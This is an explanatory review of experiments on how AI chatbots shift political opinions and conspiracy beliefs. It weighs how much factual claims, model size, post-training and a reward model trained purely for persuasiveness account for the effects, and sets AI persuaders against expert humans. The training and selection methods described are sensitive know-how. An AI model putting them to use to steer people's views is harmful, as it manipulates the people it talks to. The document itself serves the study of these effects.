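When Hackenburg and colleagues compared prompts, each extra claim went with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. They also varied the models' size, training, and knowledge of the participant. If the number of claims explains these effects too, each effect should be about as large as the extra claims predict. That is roughly true of OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o, but the researchers' own persuasion training increased persuasion far more than its few extra claims would predict.

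### Model size

Size here means the computing power that went into a model's initial training, before any post-training. A common approximation for open models is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. The smallest model in the study, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters and learned from 2.4 trillion tokens, so training it took about 7 × 10²¹ operations. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 5,000 times as many. OpenAI and xAI keep these figures private, so the researchers used outside estimates for their models.

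Across 17 models, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). But the largest models also tend to have had the most elaborate post-training. To separate the effects of scale and post-training, the researchers gave ten open models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary chatbot conversations. Among these ten, the gain was 1.83 points per tenfold increase (1.42 to 2.25). The smallest Qwen model moved opinion by 1.2 points and Llama 3.1 405B by 8.7.

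The gain may shrink as models grow. It was about 3 points per tenfold increase between the Qwen models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and about 1.4 between the 7-billion-parameter model and Llama 3.1 405B. A curve fitted the ten models slightly better than a straight line, but not by enough for the researchers to prefer it. Computing power also doesn't fully explain the differences between models, since Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen1.5-32B used nearly the same amount but moved opinion by 5.2 and 7.4 points, respectively.

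Among the seven models that their developers had post-trained, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This doesn't show that size stops mattering, because the interval includes the 1.59 points found across all models. But the models didn't rank in order of size. Grok-3, probably the largest model in the study, moved opinion by 9.1 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 11.8 for the newer version of GPT-4o.

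Hackenburg and colleagues list model size among the factors that increased persuasion to the extent that they increased the number of claims, but their supplement doesn't give claim counts for the ten open models, so readers can't check this directly. The figures they publish make it unlikely that the number of claims explains much of the effect of model size.

The largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, was 7.5 points more persuasive than the smallest. At 0.30 points per claim, it would have needed to make 25 more claims per conversation to explain that gap. The conversations used to compare these models averaged only about four claims. Llama 3.1 405B held a fifth of those conversations, so even if it had made every claim in the set, it would have averaged only about 20 per conversation. The largest and smallest models also sent about the same number of messages, roughly 7.8 per conversation.

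There is also no sign that smaller models made fewer claims than GPT-4o. The average of four claims comes from 13 models, most of them smaller than GPT-4o. On the study's other issues, where GPT-4o was the only model used, it averaged three. The difference in issues may explain the gap, but the comparison does not support the idea that larger models are more persuasive because they make more claims.

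### Two versions of GPT-4o

The study's best evidence on developers' post-training comes from comparing the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive (2.91 to 4.09). By comparison, the researchers' trend line predicts a gain of 3.19 points from using 100 times as much computing power as the largest current models.

The researchers attribute the gap to post-training because both versions are thought to be the same size, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed everything it changed. A second pair of models also suggests that post-training matters. Qwen1.5-72B moved opinion by 6.3 points after the researchers' generic post-training, while Alibaba's chat version of the same model moved it by 8.7.

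The newer GPT-4o also made many more claims than the older version. With the information prompt, it made 27.8 per conversation, compared with 10.9 for the older version. With the other seven prompts, which didn't centre on facts, it still averaged 9.4, more than three times the older version's 2.9.

The table compares the four models in the third experiment, giving each prompt equal weight. The learning column shows how strongly participants agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100, that they had learned a lot. The last two columns show each model's predicted and measured gains over the older GPT-4o. The predicted gain is 0.30 points for each extra claim.

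| Model | Claims per conversation | Learning | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.9 | 66.5 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.7 | 72.0 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.0 | 68.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Grok-3 | 15.8 | 67.1 | 3.6 | 0.6 |

Extra claims predict about two-thirds of the newer GPT-4o's gain in persuasiveness and three-quarters of GPT-4.5's. Grok-3 is an exception, because it made four times as many claims as the older GPT-4o but was barely more persuasive, and participants felt they had learned little more from it. Its claims may have been repetitive or irrelevant to the person reading them. They were also less often accurate than the other models' claims.

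Models released since then may make even more claims, but this is less clear. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr counted 12,681 claims in 6,324 messages from gpt-5.6-terra, or 2.0 per message, almost three times the UK study's average of 0.70. They think the newer model is the most likely reason, but they didn't run a controlled comparison.

The prompt may be a better explanation. The chatbot, gpt-5.6-terra, always had the information prompt, while the figure of 0.70 averages over all eight prompts and many weaker models. With the information prompt in the UK study's third experiment, the older GPT-4o made roughly 1.7 claims per message and the newer one, from March 2025, made about 4. That is about twice as many as gpt-5.6-terra made, though the two studies may not have split claims in the same way.

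### Training models to persuade

OpenAI presumably had many aims in training GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models for persuasion alone, using two methods.

The first method uses a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The researchers made one by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from their first experiment. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so a five-turn conversation became five examples of increasing length. From each example, GPT-4o learned to predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be. It also learned to predict the participant's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped prevent it from memorising the examples.

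The persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies to each message in the second experiment and 20 in the third. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The persuading model itself didn't change.

All the candidates followed the same prompt. If the prompt called for storytelling, the reward model chose among 12 storytelling replies and couldn't pick a list of statistics. This let the researchers separate the reward model's effect from the prompt's, but it also limited how many claims the reward model could add. They expect a reward model choosing among replies to different prompts would do better.

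The second method, supervised fine-tuning, changes the model itself by training it on examples until it writes in a similar way. To find good examples, the researchers dropped conversations with the weakest models, then predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue and personal characteristics. They kept the quarter of conversations after which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained on 9,270 of these.

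The researchers tested both methods on two open models, separately and together. The table shows the persuasive effects.

| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

On average, the reward model added 2.32 points. Fine-tuning added 0.26, which could easily be chance. The study's headline claim that post-training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive is based on the increase from 5.9 to 9.0 points.

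Fine-tuning may have failed because its examples weren't especially good. People differ far more in how much they change their minds than prompts differ in persuasiveness, so many of the conversations the researchers kept may have been ordinary ones with people who were easy to persuade. The reward model was trained on failures as well as successes, which should have made it easier to tell what the successful conversations had in common.

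With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, was about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. But the reward model that scored every candidate reply was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment didn't test what a small model can do without help from a large one.

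The reward model increased persuasiveness much less in models that their developers had already post-trained. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would give the reward model less variation to choose from.

### Personal information

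In each experiment, about half of the chatbots had personal information about the participant. In the first experiment, this was the participant's initial rating of the policy and written reasons for it. In the other two, the researchers also used nine personal details, including age, education, party and trust in AI, to train models or to help the reward model choose replies.

Personalization added 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64), and every version added less than 1 point. This measures only the effect of knowing something about participants in advance, because every chatbot could adapt to what they wrote during the conversation.

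At 0.30 points per claim, 1.4 extra claims would account for the whole effect of personalization. The study doesn't report whether personalized chatbots made more claims. In the largest set of conversations, they didn't have more opportunity to do so, since they sent slightly fewer messages than the other chatbots under seven of the eight prompts.

### Comparing the gains with the added claims

The next table applies the rate of 0.30 points per claim to five of the changes for which the study reports claim counts. The information prompt is compared with the average of the other seven prompts.

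| Change | Added claims | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information prompt, newer GPT-4o | 18.4 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | 7.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Reward model, open models | 1.15 | 0.35 | 2.32 |
| Reward model, developer-trained models, third experiment | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning, open models | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

At the usual rate of persuasion per claim, the reward model's extra claims would explain only about 15% of its gain with the open models and 12% with the developer-trained ones. To explain the whole gain with the open models, each extra claim would have to add 2 points, almost seven times the usual rate. Even at the top of the rate's 95% interval, 0.38 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only 19% of that gain.

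Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the reward model added more claims where it added more persuasion, and treat this as evidence that claims drive persuasion. The two do rise together, but not by the amounts this explanation predicts. The same pattern would appear if the reward model favoured some other quality, such as answering the participant's main objection, and replies with that quality happened to contain slightly more claims.

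The small number of added claims also suggests that the reward model hadn't learned to treat more claims as more persuasive. If it had, it should have kept choosing the candidates with the most claims. Over about six messages, this could have added far more than 1.15 claims, unless nearly all the candidates had the same number. The researchers don't report how much the candidates' claim counts differed.

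### What else the reward model may have changed

These results are consistent with the finding that claim counts account for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between conditions. That figure mostly reflects comparisons in which the number of claims varied widely. In the third experiment, the average ranged from about 2 claims with the moral reframing prompt to 35 for Grok-3 with the information prompt. The reward model changed the count by only about one claim, so it could increase persuasion almost entirely by other means without much effect on the 44% figure.

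Part of the gap may come from assuming that every claim adds the same amount, when the first few may matter more. In their 2026 study of expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues related persuasion to the logarithm of the claim count, so each doubling adds the same number of points.

The information prompt gives a rough estimate of how much persuasion increases when the number of claims doubles. The prompt took the newer GPT-4o from 9.4 claims to 27.8, about 1.6 doublings, and added 3.5 points, or 2.3 points per doubling. Chatbots in the second experiment averaged about five claims, so 1.15 more claims is roughly 0.3 of a doubling and should add 0.7 points. This is twice the earlier prediction but still only about 30% of the reward model's gain.

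The reward model may also have chosen better claims. A reply with two findings that answer a person's objection may persuade more than one with three findings that don't. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned offer some support for this. The reward model raised these ratings by 3.3 points with the open models. Across prompts, each extra point on this scale was associated with 0.40 points of persuasion, so the increase predicts a 1.3-point gain in persuasion, more than half of the actual 2.32-point gain.

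That estimate may be too high, because people may have given higher ratings as a result of changing their minds. But the ratings, unlike the claim count, correctly predict that Grok-3 would be only slightly more persuasive than the older GPT-4o, despite Grok-3's many claims.

Conversations were also slightly shorter with the reward model. Llama 3.1 8B sent an average of 5.9 messages with it and 6.4 without it, so claims per message rose by a larger proportion than claims per conversation. If people respond to the density of claims, the number of claims per conversation understates what the reward model changed.

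The remaining explanations have little to do with facts. The chosen replies may have been clearer, friendlier or more confident, or may have argued better from fairness or common sense. Researchers could test this by having the reward model choose only among candidates with the same number of claims. If choosing this way still added about 2 points, the number of claims couldn't be the reason.

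## What happens when the facts are taken out or cut down?

Two studies have used ablations in which a chatbot kept the same task but was forbidden to use facts. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, did this with chatbots arguing for election candidates. Costello and colleagues did it in conversations about conspiracy theories, and also tested shorter arguments with fewer claims. In both studies, banning facts removed most of the persuasive effect. Shortening the arguments, which only Costello and colleagues tested, reduced the effect much less.

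### Election conversations without facts

Lin and colleagues studied 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates, from 0 for one to 100 for the other, and wrote about a topic that mattered to their vote. Each participant then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates. The conversation had three rounds and, in the American experiment, lasted about six minutes, according to Science News.

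These experiments had no control group, so the main result compares people who talked to a chatbot supporting one candidate with people who talked to a chatbot supporting the other. After the conversation, the two groups differed by 2.9 points in the US, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Because the two chatbots moved people in opposite directions, each accounts for only about half of the gap. In Canada, for example, the chatbot for Mark Carney moved people 4.6 points towards him, and the one for Pierre Poilievre moved them 5.2 points the other way.

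Science News also reports roughly 10 points for Canada and Poland, but that figure is the effect of a single chatbot on people who preferred the other candidate. The average of about 5 points includes people who already supported the chatbot's candidate and had less room to increase their support.

The American gap may be smaller because most voters already had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Another experiment by the same researchers, on a less familiar question, fits this explanation. Before a Massachusetts vote on legalizing psychedelic drugs, the gap between people who heard the case for voting yes and those who heard the case for voting no was 22.7 points among 193 people without extreme opinions.

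In Canada and Poland, some of the chatbots were instructed to avoid facts, evidence and reasoning. The standard instructions were to take a "fact-based" approach, use analogies, be respectful and address the participant's concerns. The table shows how far each chatbot moved people towards its candidate, compared with their ratings before the conversation.

| Candidate the chatbot supported | Standard prompt | No facts |
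|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.2 | 0.4 |

The ban on facts cut the gap between opposing chatbots by 5.9 points in Canada (95% interval 2.5 to 9.3), or 59%, and by 7.7 points in Poland (3.7 to 11.8), or 78%. Withholding personal information from the Polish chatbots cut the gap by only 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

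When the chatbot argued for Nawrocki without using facts, his supporters moved 3.3 points away from him. Lin and colleagues attribute this shift to the chatbot, but people who start near one end of a scale tend to give a less extreme answer the second time anyway. Without a control group, it is hard to tell how much of the shift the chatbot caused.

The evidence on voting intentions points the same way but is weaker. In Canada, the ban reduced the chatbots' effect on the share of people intending to vote for Poilievre from 9.8 to 2.9 percentage points. The reductions for Carney and for both Polish candidates in the first round of voting were smaller, and each could be due to chance.

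At the UK rate of 0.30 points per claim, a lower claim count would explain these losses only if each chatbot made about 10 fewer claims per conversation in Canada and 13 fewer in Poland. That would be a large drop for three rounds of conversation, especially since the standard prompt asked for succinct replies. The ban probably reduced persuasion by more than the missing claims alone would explain.

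Participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may differ in real political settings. This could matter for the ban in particular, because people who expect a chatbot to try to persuade them may be more likely to notice that it gives no evidence.

### Conspiracy beliefs without evidence

Costello and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory in their own words and gave their reasons for believing it. A language model summarized the belief in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered 50 or higher, and the average was about 81. In the standard version, a chatbot argued against the theory for three rounds and participants then rated the same sentence again,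 so a successful conversation would lower the rating.

The first experiment, with 1,290 people and GPT-4, compared the standard version with seven variants. Three of these changed what the chatbot wrote:

- In "No Facts", the chatbot had to persuade without counterevidence, alternative explanations or any kind of reasoning, but still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false.
- In "Concise", it had to keep its replies as short as it could while still being persuasive.
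- In "Just-the-Facts", it had to describe the evidence accurately, and its prompt didn't ask it to persuade.

| Version | Words | Claims | Specific empirical claims | Fall in belief (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,226 | 26.2 | 12.5 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| No Facts | 829 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |
| Concise | 588 | 17.7 | 7.9 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Just-the-Facts | 1,340 | 33.2 | 17.7 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |

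Only the No Facts version did clearly worse than the standard version. Among people who started above 50, 16.5% ended below 50 after a standard conversation, compared with 5.7% after a No Facts conversation.

The 3.8-point fall probably overstates the chatbot's effect without facts. In the second experiment, people who talked to a chatbot about pets, firefighters or the medical system lowered their ratings by 1.4 points, although nobody had argued with them. Subtracting those 1.4 points from both figures leaves about 2.4 points for No Facts and 9.5 for the standard version. On this rough estimate, banning facts removed about three-quarters of the effect, similar to the loss in Poland.

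The other variants in the first experiment did not change the chatbot's instructions. Telling participants in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. These results partly address Nature Asia's concern, though only for conspiracy beliefs and only for chatbots that could use evidence.

### What else the ban removed

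The No Facts prompt removed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. By GPT-4o's ratings, 80% of the chatbot's first messages in the standard version cited credible sources and 63% mentioned agreement among experts, compared with 2% and 3% under No Facts. The No Facts chatbot also did far less to rebut the participant's own reasons or to suggest other explanations for the events.

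Without facts, the chatbot used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. The first message encouraged empathy in 91% of No Facts conversations, compared with 54% of standard ones. The chatbot asked one participant, who believed that the US government had organized the September 11 attacks, to think about the grief of the victims' families. The participant's belief stayed at 60. Participants in the No Facts condition complained more often that the chatbot went off topic (24%, compared with 4% in the other versions).

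The loss could therefore come from missing facts, missing logic, missing sources, a failure to answer the person's reasons, or stories that people found irrelevant. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the facts in their experiment as a set of properties that occur together.

They also used a statistical model to divide the loss among the chatbot's strategies. It attributes 11.1 points to weaker rebuttal and 3.1 points to fewer sources and experts. But its total for all the strategies is 16.0 points, about twice the 8.1 points lost under the ban in the conversations they analysed. The model's estimate for a chatbot that offers almost no rebuttal is an extrapolation, because chatbots in the other conditions rarely offered so little. The model supports the idea that rebuttal matters, but its figures are too high to take literally.

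Length is easier to rule out as an explanation. No Facts conversations were about a third shorter than standard ones, but Concise conversations were even shorter and weren't detectably less persuasive than standard ones.

The ban also didn't fully work. In one conversation, with a participant who believed that an ancient group secretly controls society, the chatbot asked them to consider how hard it is to keep a secret among a few friends, and then to imagine a worldwide group keeping one for centuries. This is a reasoned argument against the theory, although it contains no facts to look up. The participant's belief fell from 75 to 50. The election chatbots also still used some facts under the ban. The analysis of accuracy in Canada includes 2,978 ratings from standard conversations and about 1,500 from a nearly equal number of conversations under the ban.

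Lin and colleagues had two language models rate the strategies in their conversations and found a similar combination of changes. Chatbots under the ban used less evidence, but they also asked fewer thought-provoking questions and did less to answer objections in advance.

This may explain why the ban looks so much more damaging than a low claim count in the UK study. The deep canvassing chatbots in that study made very few claims and still moved opinion by almost 7 points, but their prompt didn't stop them from giving reasons.

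### One message or a conversation

Ending the exchange after one message also cuts the number of claims. Costello and colleagues tried this in their second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2. Some participants had the standard three-round conversation, and others read a single message that addressed the reasons they had given.

Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation and 11.8 after the single message. Relative to the control group, the effects were 13.1 and 10.3 points, so the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect (58% to 101%). The interval just includes 100%, which would mean the conversation added nothing beyond the message.

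More people dropped out of the conversation (5.1%) than the single message (0.8%). If everyone who left had kept their original belief, the effect would be 12.5 points for the conversation and 10.3 points for the message, or 82% of the conversation's effect.

In the UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was between 41% and 52% more persuasive than a static message. The conspiracy experiment instead reported the message's effect as a share of the conversation's. On that scale, the message in the UK study had between 66% (1/1.52) and 71% (1/1.41) of the conversation's effect. Both figures fall inside the conspiracy experiment's interval, so the results are compatible.

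Neither comparison isolates the effect of replying to the participant, because a conversation also leaves room for more facts. The standard conversation contained 42.6 claims, while the single message contained 18.8. If the extra claims produced the conversation's whole advantage of 2.8 points, each would have added about 0.12 points, less than half the UK rate.

### Testing the UK slope

The Concise version in the first experiment provides a similar test. It cut the number of claims by 8.5, which at 0.30 points per claim should have reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points. The next table shows the same calculation for all four changes. The actual figures adjust for people's initial belief, so they differ slightly from the result of subtracting one fall in belief from another.

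| Version | Change in claims | Predicted change in effect | Actual change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Facts | −19.1 | −5.7 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Concise | −8.5 | −2.6 | +2.7 (−1.5 to +6.9) |
| Just-the-Facts | +7.0 | +2.1 | +0.6 (−3.7 to +4.9) |
| Single message | −23.8 | −7.1 | −2.8 (−5.7 to +0.1) |

The slope predicts a loss of 2.6 points for Concise, but the estimate is a gain of 2.69 points. The interval runs from −1.49 to 6.90, which excludes the predicted loss. The single message lost less than half as much as the slope predicts, and its interval also excludes the prediction.

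The table also shows that the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The single message removed more claims than No Facts but lost only about a fifth of the standard effect, while No Facts lost about two-thirds. The two versions come from different experiments with different models, but the contrast is large. The single message still contained about seven specific empirical claims that addressed the participant's theory, while the No Facts conversation contained hardly any.

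The UK slope may still be right, because Costello and colleagues' extraction method probably finds more claims in the same text than the UK method does. If the UK method had found only half as many, Concise would have removed about four claims instead of 8.5, and the predicted loss would be 1.3 points, which is inside the interval.

Using a curve instead gives the same estimate. At the newer GPT-4o's rate of about 2.3 points per doubling of claims, a drop from 26.2 claims to 17.7 also predicts a loss of 1.3 points.

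The outcomes differ too, since the UK scale measures support for a policy and the conspiracy scale measures confidence that a statement is true. Facts bear more directly on confidence in a statement's truth, and there is no reason to expect one claim to have the same effect on both scales.

The experiment was also too small to detect a modest loss reliably. With 137 people in the Concise group, Costello and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6.8 points. For the other variants that showed no clear difference, the figure was around 6 points. If brevity really reduced the effect by 2.6 points, the chance of detecting it was less than one in five. The interval for Concise excludes such a loss only because the estimate happened to be positive, and with seven variants, one or two are likely to look better than they are. A second calculation by the researchers, which makes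 weaker assumptions about how people's answers vary, does not rule out a loss of up to about 2.1 points.

The Concise condition also changed more than the number of claims. When the chatbot had to be brief, it kept most of its rebuttal but cut much of the friendly material, such as praise for the participant's curiosity or talk of shared values. Shorter messages may also be easier to read. If these changes made the messages more persuasive, they could have hidden a loss of persuasion from the missing claims.

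Just-the-Facts added seven claims without a detectable gain in persuasion, but the chatbot was also much less friendly and no longer had the goal of persuading. The extra claims may have helped while the colder tone did harm.

### Needing evidence and needing a lot of it

Despite these uncertainties, the Concise result is strong evidence against the version of the volume account in which a chatbot needs a great many facts to have a large effect. The researchers estimate that the brief chatbot kept at least 88% of the standard effect with a third fewer claims and half the words. The evidence that a chatbot needs some relevant facts or reasoning is much stronger, because banning both greatly reduced the effect in three countries and on two kinds of subject.

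No Facts and Concise differ in more than the amount of evidence, because only No Facts forbids reasoning. Together they therefore don't show the smallest amount of evidence that is effective. Costello and colleagues warn against joining these results into a curve that rises steeply up to some small number of claims and then stays flat.

The researchers suggest that persuasion may depend on having the right counterevidence rather than a lot of it. Across conversations in both experiments, each additional specific empirical claim was associated with almost no difference in how much belief fell (−0.003 points, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.09). This comparison wasn't randomized, so it is weaker evidence.

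The amount of evidence may also matter more for some subjects than for others. If someone thinks the moon landing was fake mainly because the flag seemed to wave, explaining that the flag had a rod along its top edge answers that reason, and ten more facts about the Apollo programme may add little. Support for a lower speed limit depends on safety, cost, travel time and fairness, so a new fact is more likely to address a consideration that earlier facts did not. The number of claims could therefore matter for British policy issues even if it matters little for conspiracy theories, but neither study tested this idea.

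A direct test would hold the arguments constant and vary only how many facts support each one. For example, every chatbot could make the same three arguments for a policy, each supported by one, three or six facts, with the number chosen at random. Such an experiment would need far more people than the 120 to 140 in most of the conspiracy study's conditions, because the differences may be only one or two points.

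## Do AI systems beat human persuaders because they make more claims?

Chatbots write much faster than people, so they can fit far more factual claims into a conversation of the same length. If making more claims is more persuasive, chatbots should have an advantage over human persuaders, and slowing them down should shrink it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested both predictions in their 2026 comparison of AI systems with expert persuaders.

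Earlier comparisons had no clear winner. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, although results varied widely between studies. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates and won 51.2% of them, according to independent judges' ratings. But a judge can decide who won a debate without being persuaded, and Llama 3.1 405B is much older than most of the models in the expert comparison.

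### Four groups of human persuaders

Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran three experiments on political opinions and a fourth on charitable donations. In the political experiments, each participant discussed one of ten statements about UK policy, such as that the country should keep the monarchy or that it should raise the state pension age. As participants arrived, a website paired them with a human persuader, an AI persuader or the control group's chatbot, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

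The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All of them had the information prompt from the 2025 study, so the experiments compare people with chatbots told to use many facts. The next table shows how many more points the AI systems moved opinion than each human group did.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | People recruited through Prolific | 8.2 |
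| Tournament winners | Laypeople who won a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Debaters from world championships | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The experts had good reasons to try hard, including bonuses of £1,000. The debaters each practised on about five real participants before the first experiment. The canvassers received the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour. They moved opinion by 6.9 points compared with the control group. The AI systems moved it 5.9 points more than that (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5), so their effect was almost twice as large.

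Skill did make a difference. The debaters came 3.6 points closer to the AI than laypeople did. The canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners despite their long experience, perhaps because most of it came from speaking to people rather than typing.

Human persuaders were no less effective in their later conversations than in their first ones, so tiredness doesn't explain the gap. Dropout is a more serious worry, because in the first two experiments people who had talked to an AI were less likely to leave before the final questions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore calculated the AI's lead under the least favourable assumption about who had left, and AI was still more persuasive.

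However, the chat website may have held the human persuaders back. It disabled copying and pasting, to prevent the use of AI-written text, and didn't let them type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send more facts per minute than these experts. The experiments therefore measure AI's lead over people who write every message from scratch.

### Coaching the debaters

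In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both sides, by helping the debaters and by restricting the AI.

The debaters received a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have said at important moments in their conversations. They had never received feedback on their persuasiveness before.

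Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more factual claims, or about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies an increase from roughly 3 to 4.6. But it didn't make them significantly more persuasive. The AI's lead over the coached debaters was 4.1 points, only half a point less than its lead over debaters without coaching.

The increase in claims was too small to be a good test of whether claims matter. At the 2025 study's rate of 0.30 points per claim, 1.6 extra claims should add about 0.5 points. The interval around the AI's lead over the canvassers extends 1.6 points in each direction, and the estimates for the debaters are probably about as uncertain, so a gain of half a point would be very hard to detect.

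The coached debaters still made only about an eighth as many claims as the AI, which averaged 37 per conversation. They had seen what the AI would say, so they presumably knew that it relied on facts, but they couldn't produce facts nearly as fast.

### Slowing the AI down

The researchers also created a constrained AI, which had to write and reply at the pace of the debaters in the first experiment. Those debaters averaged 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply, or about 33 words a minute. People usually speak several times faster than that.

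The delay was easy to impose, because the website could hold each message back for a randomly chosen time. The length was harder to control, because some models kept writing too much and others too little when told to aim for a given number of words. The researchers solved this by giving each model a new target every day:

new target = (debaters' average − share collected × model's average so far) / (1 − share collected)

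Suppose a model has averaged 60 words per message when 40% of the conversations are complete. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. If it keeps to 45 words from then on, it will finish with an average of 51. The constrained AI therefore matched the debaters' average message length, but its individual messages could be longer or shorter than a debater's.

Under these limits, the AI's claim count fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

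The limits also lowered participants' ratings of their conversation partner, mainly the ratings that concern information. This is what we would expect if the AI is more persuasive than humans because it supplies more information.

| Rating of the partner | Change under the limits (points) |
|---|---|
| Strength of the partner's arguments | −11.8 |
| How much the participant learned | −11.8 |
| Feeling understood | −6.8 |
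| Enjoyment | −6.4 |
| How human the partner seemed | +7.5 |

The falls in enjoyment and feeling understood are still large. Waiting a minute and a half for a short reply is annoying, and a partner with only 51 words has little room to acknowledge what the other person said. As in the 2025 study, the ratings may also partly reflect whether people had changed their minds.

Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, a summary of this research, says the gap "disappeared entirely" and recommends limits on speed and length that AI companies and regulators could adopt. But the tie was with the coached debaters, who were among the best persuaders the researchers could find. If the same limits cut the AI's lead over every group by 4.1 points, it would still lead the canvassers by 1.8 points and laypeople by 4.1.

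The constrained AI also had longer conversations than the coached debaters, averaging 6.4 turns compared with 4.7, so it sent about a third more messages. It did not beat the debaters despite this advantage.

### How much of the claim gap comes from speed

People make fewer claims than AI systems because they write more slowly and know fewer facts. The constrained AI helps to separate these two reasons.

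The constrained AI made 12 claims in 6.4 messages, or about 1.9 per message, while the coached debaters made about one per message. Even when writing at a debater's pace, the AI fit more facts into each message, presumably because it could recall them without effort and state them briefly.

Even so, no debater could have matched the unconstrained AI's 37 claims. At 1.9 claims per message, that would take about 20 messages, but the website ended conversations after ten turns. At 92 seconds each, 20 messages would also take half an hour, without counting the participant's replies.

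If the debaters had packed facts into their 4.7 messages as tightly as the constrained AI did, they would have made about 9 claims instead of 4.6. Most of the gap between 4.6 and 37 therefore comes from throughput (how much text a persuader can produce in a given time), and a smaller part comes from knowing or choosing to use more facts.

Only the AI's throughput seems to have helped it persuade. When the researchers removed that advantage, the AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive than they were.

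### Claims as a predictor across people and machines

The second kind of evidence is statistical. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the average claim count and the persuasive effect for each of 13 conditions, which included human groups as well as AI systems. They used the logarithm of the claim count:

persuasive effect = a + b × log(claims)

This formula, in which each doubling of the claim count adds the same number of points, accounted for 89% of the variation between conditions (R² = 0.89). Counting only the accurate claims lowers the R² to 0.75. An R² of 0.89 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.94, compared with 0.77 across prompts in the 2025 study.

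The fit was just as good among the human groups alone (0.89) and among the AI systems alone (0.90). This matters because a single line through both could have a high R² just by connecting a cluster of persuasive AI systems to a cluster of less persuasive people, even if the difference between them had nothing to do with facts. The result for people is weak support by itself, since the experiments had no more than five human groups, and a line often fits so few points well by chance.

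Across the 13 conditions, the number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The 2025 study hadn't separated the two, and comparing only 13 averages can't fully separate them either. But the result is consistent with the experiment on conspiracy theories in which Costello and colleagues halved the number of words without a detectable loss of persuasion.

The researchers then asked whether any of the AI's lead remained after they took claims into account. They predicted each participant's final opinion from the claim count and from whether the persuader was human:

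final opinion = b × log(claims) + c × human + other terms

The other terms include the participant's initial opinion and the issue. The variable "human" is 1 for a human persuader and 0 for an AI, so c measures how much more or less persuasive a person is than an AI that makes the same number of claims. If claims explain none of the AIs' lead, c should be between −4 and −8 points, depending on the mix of human groups. If they explain all of it, c should be zero.

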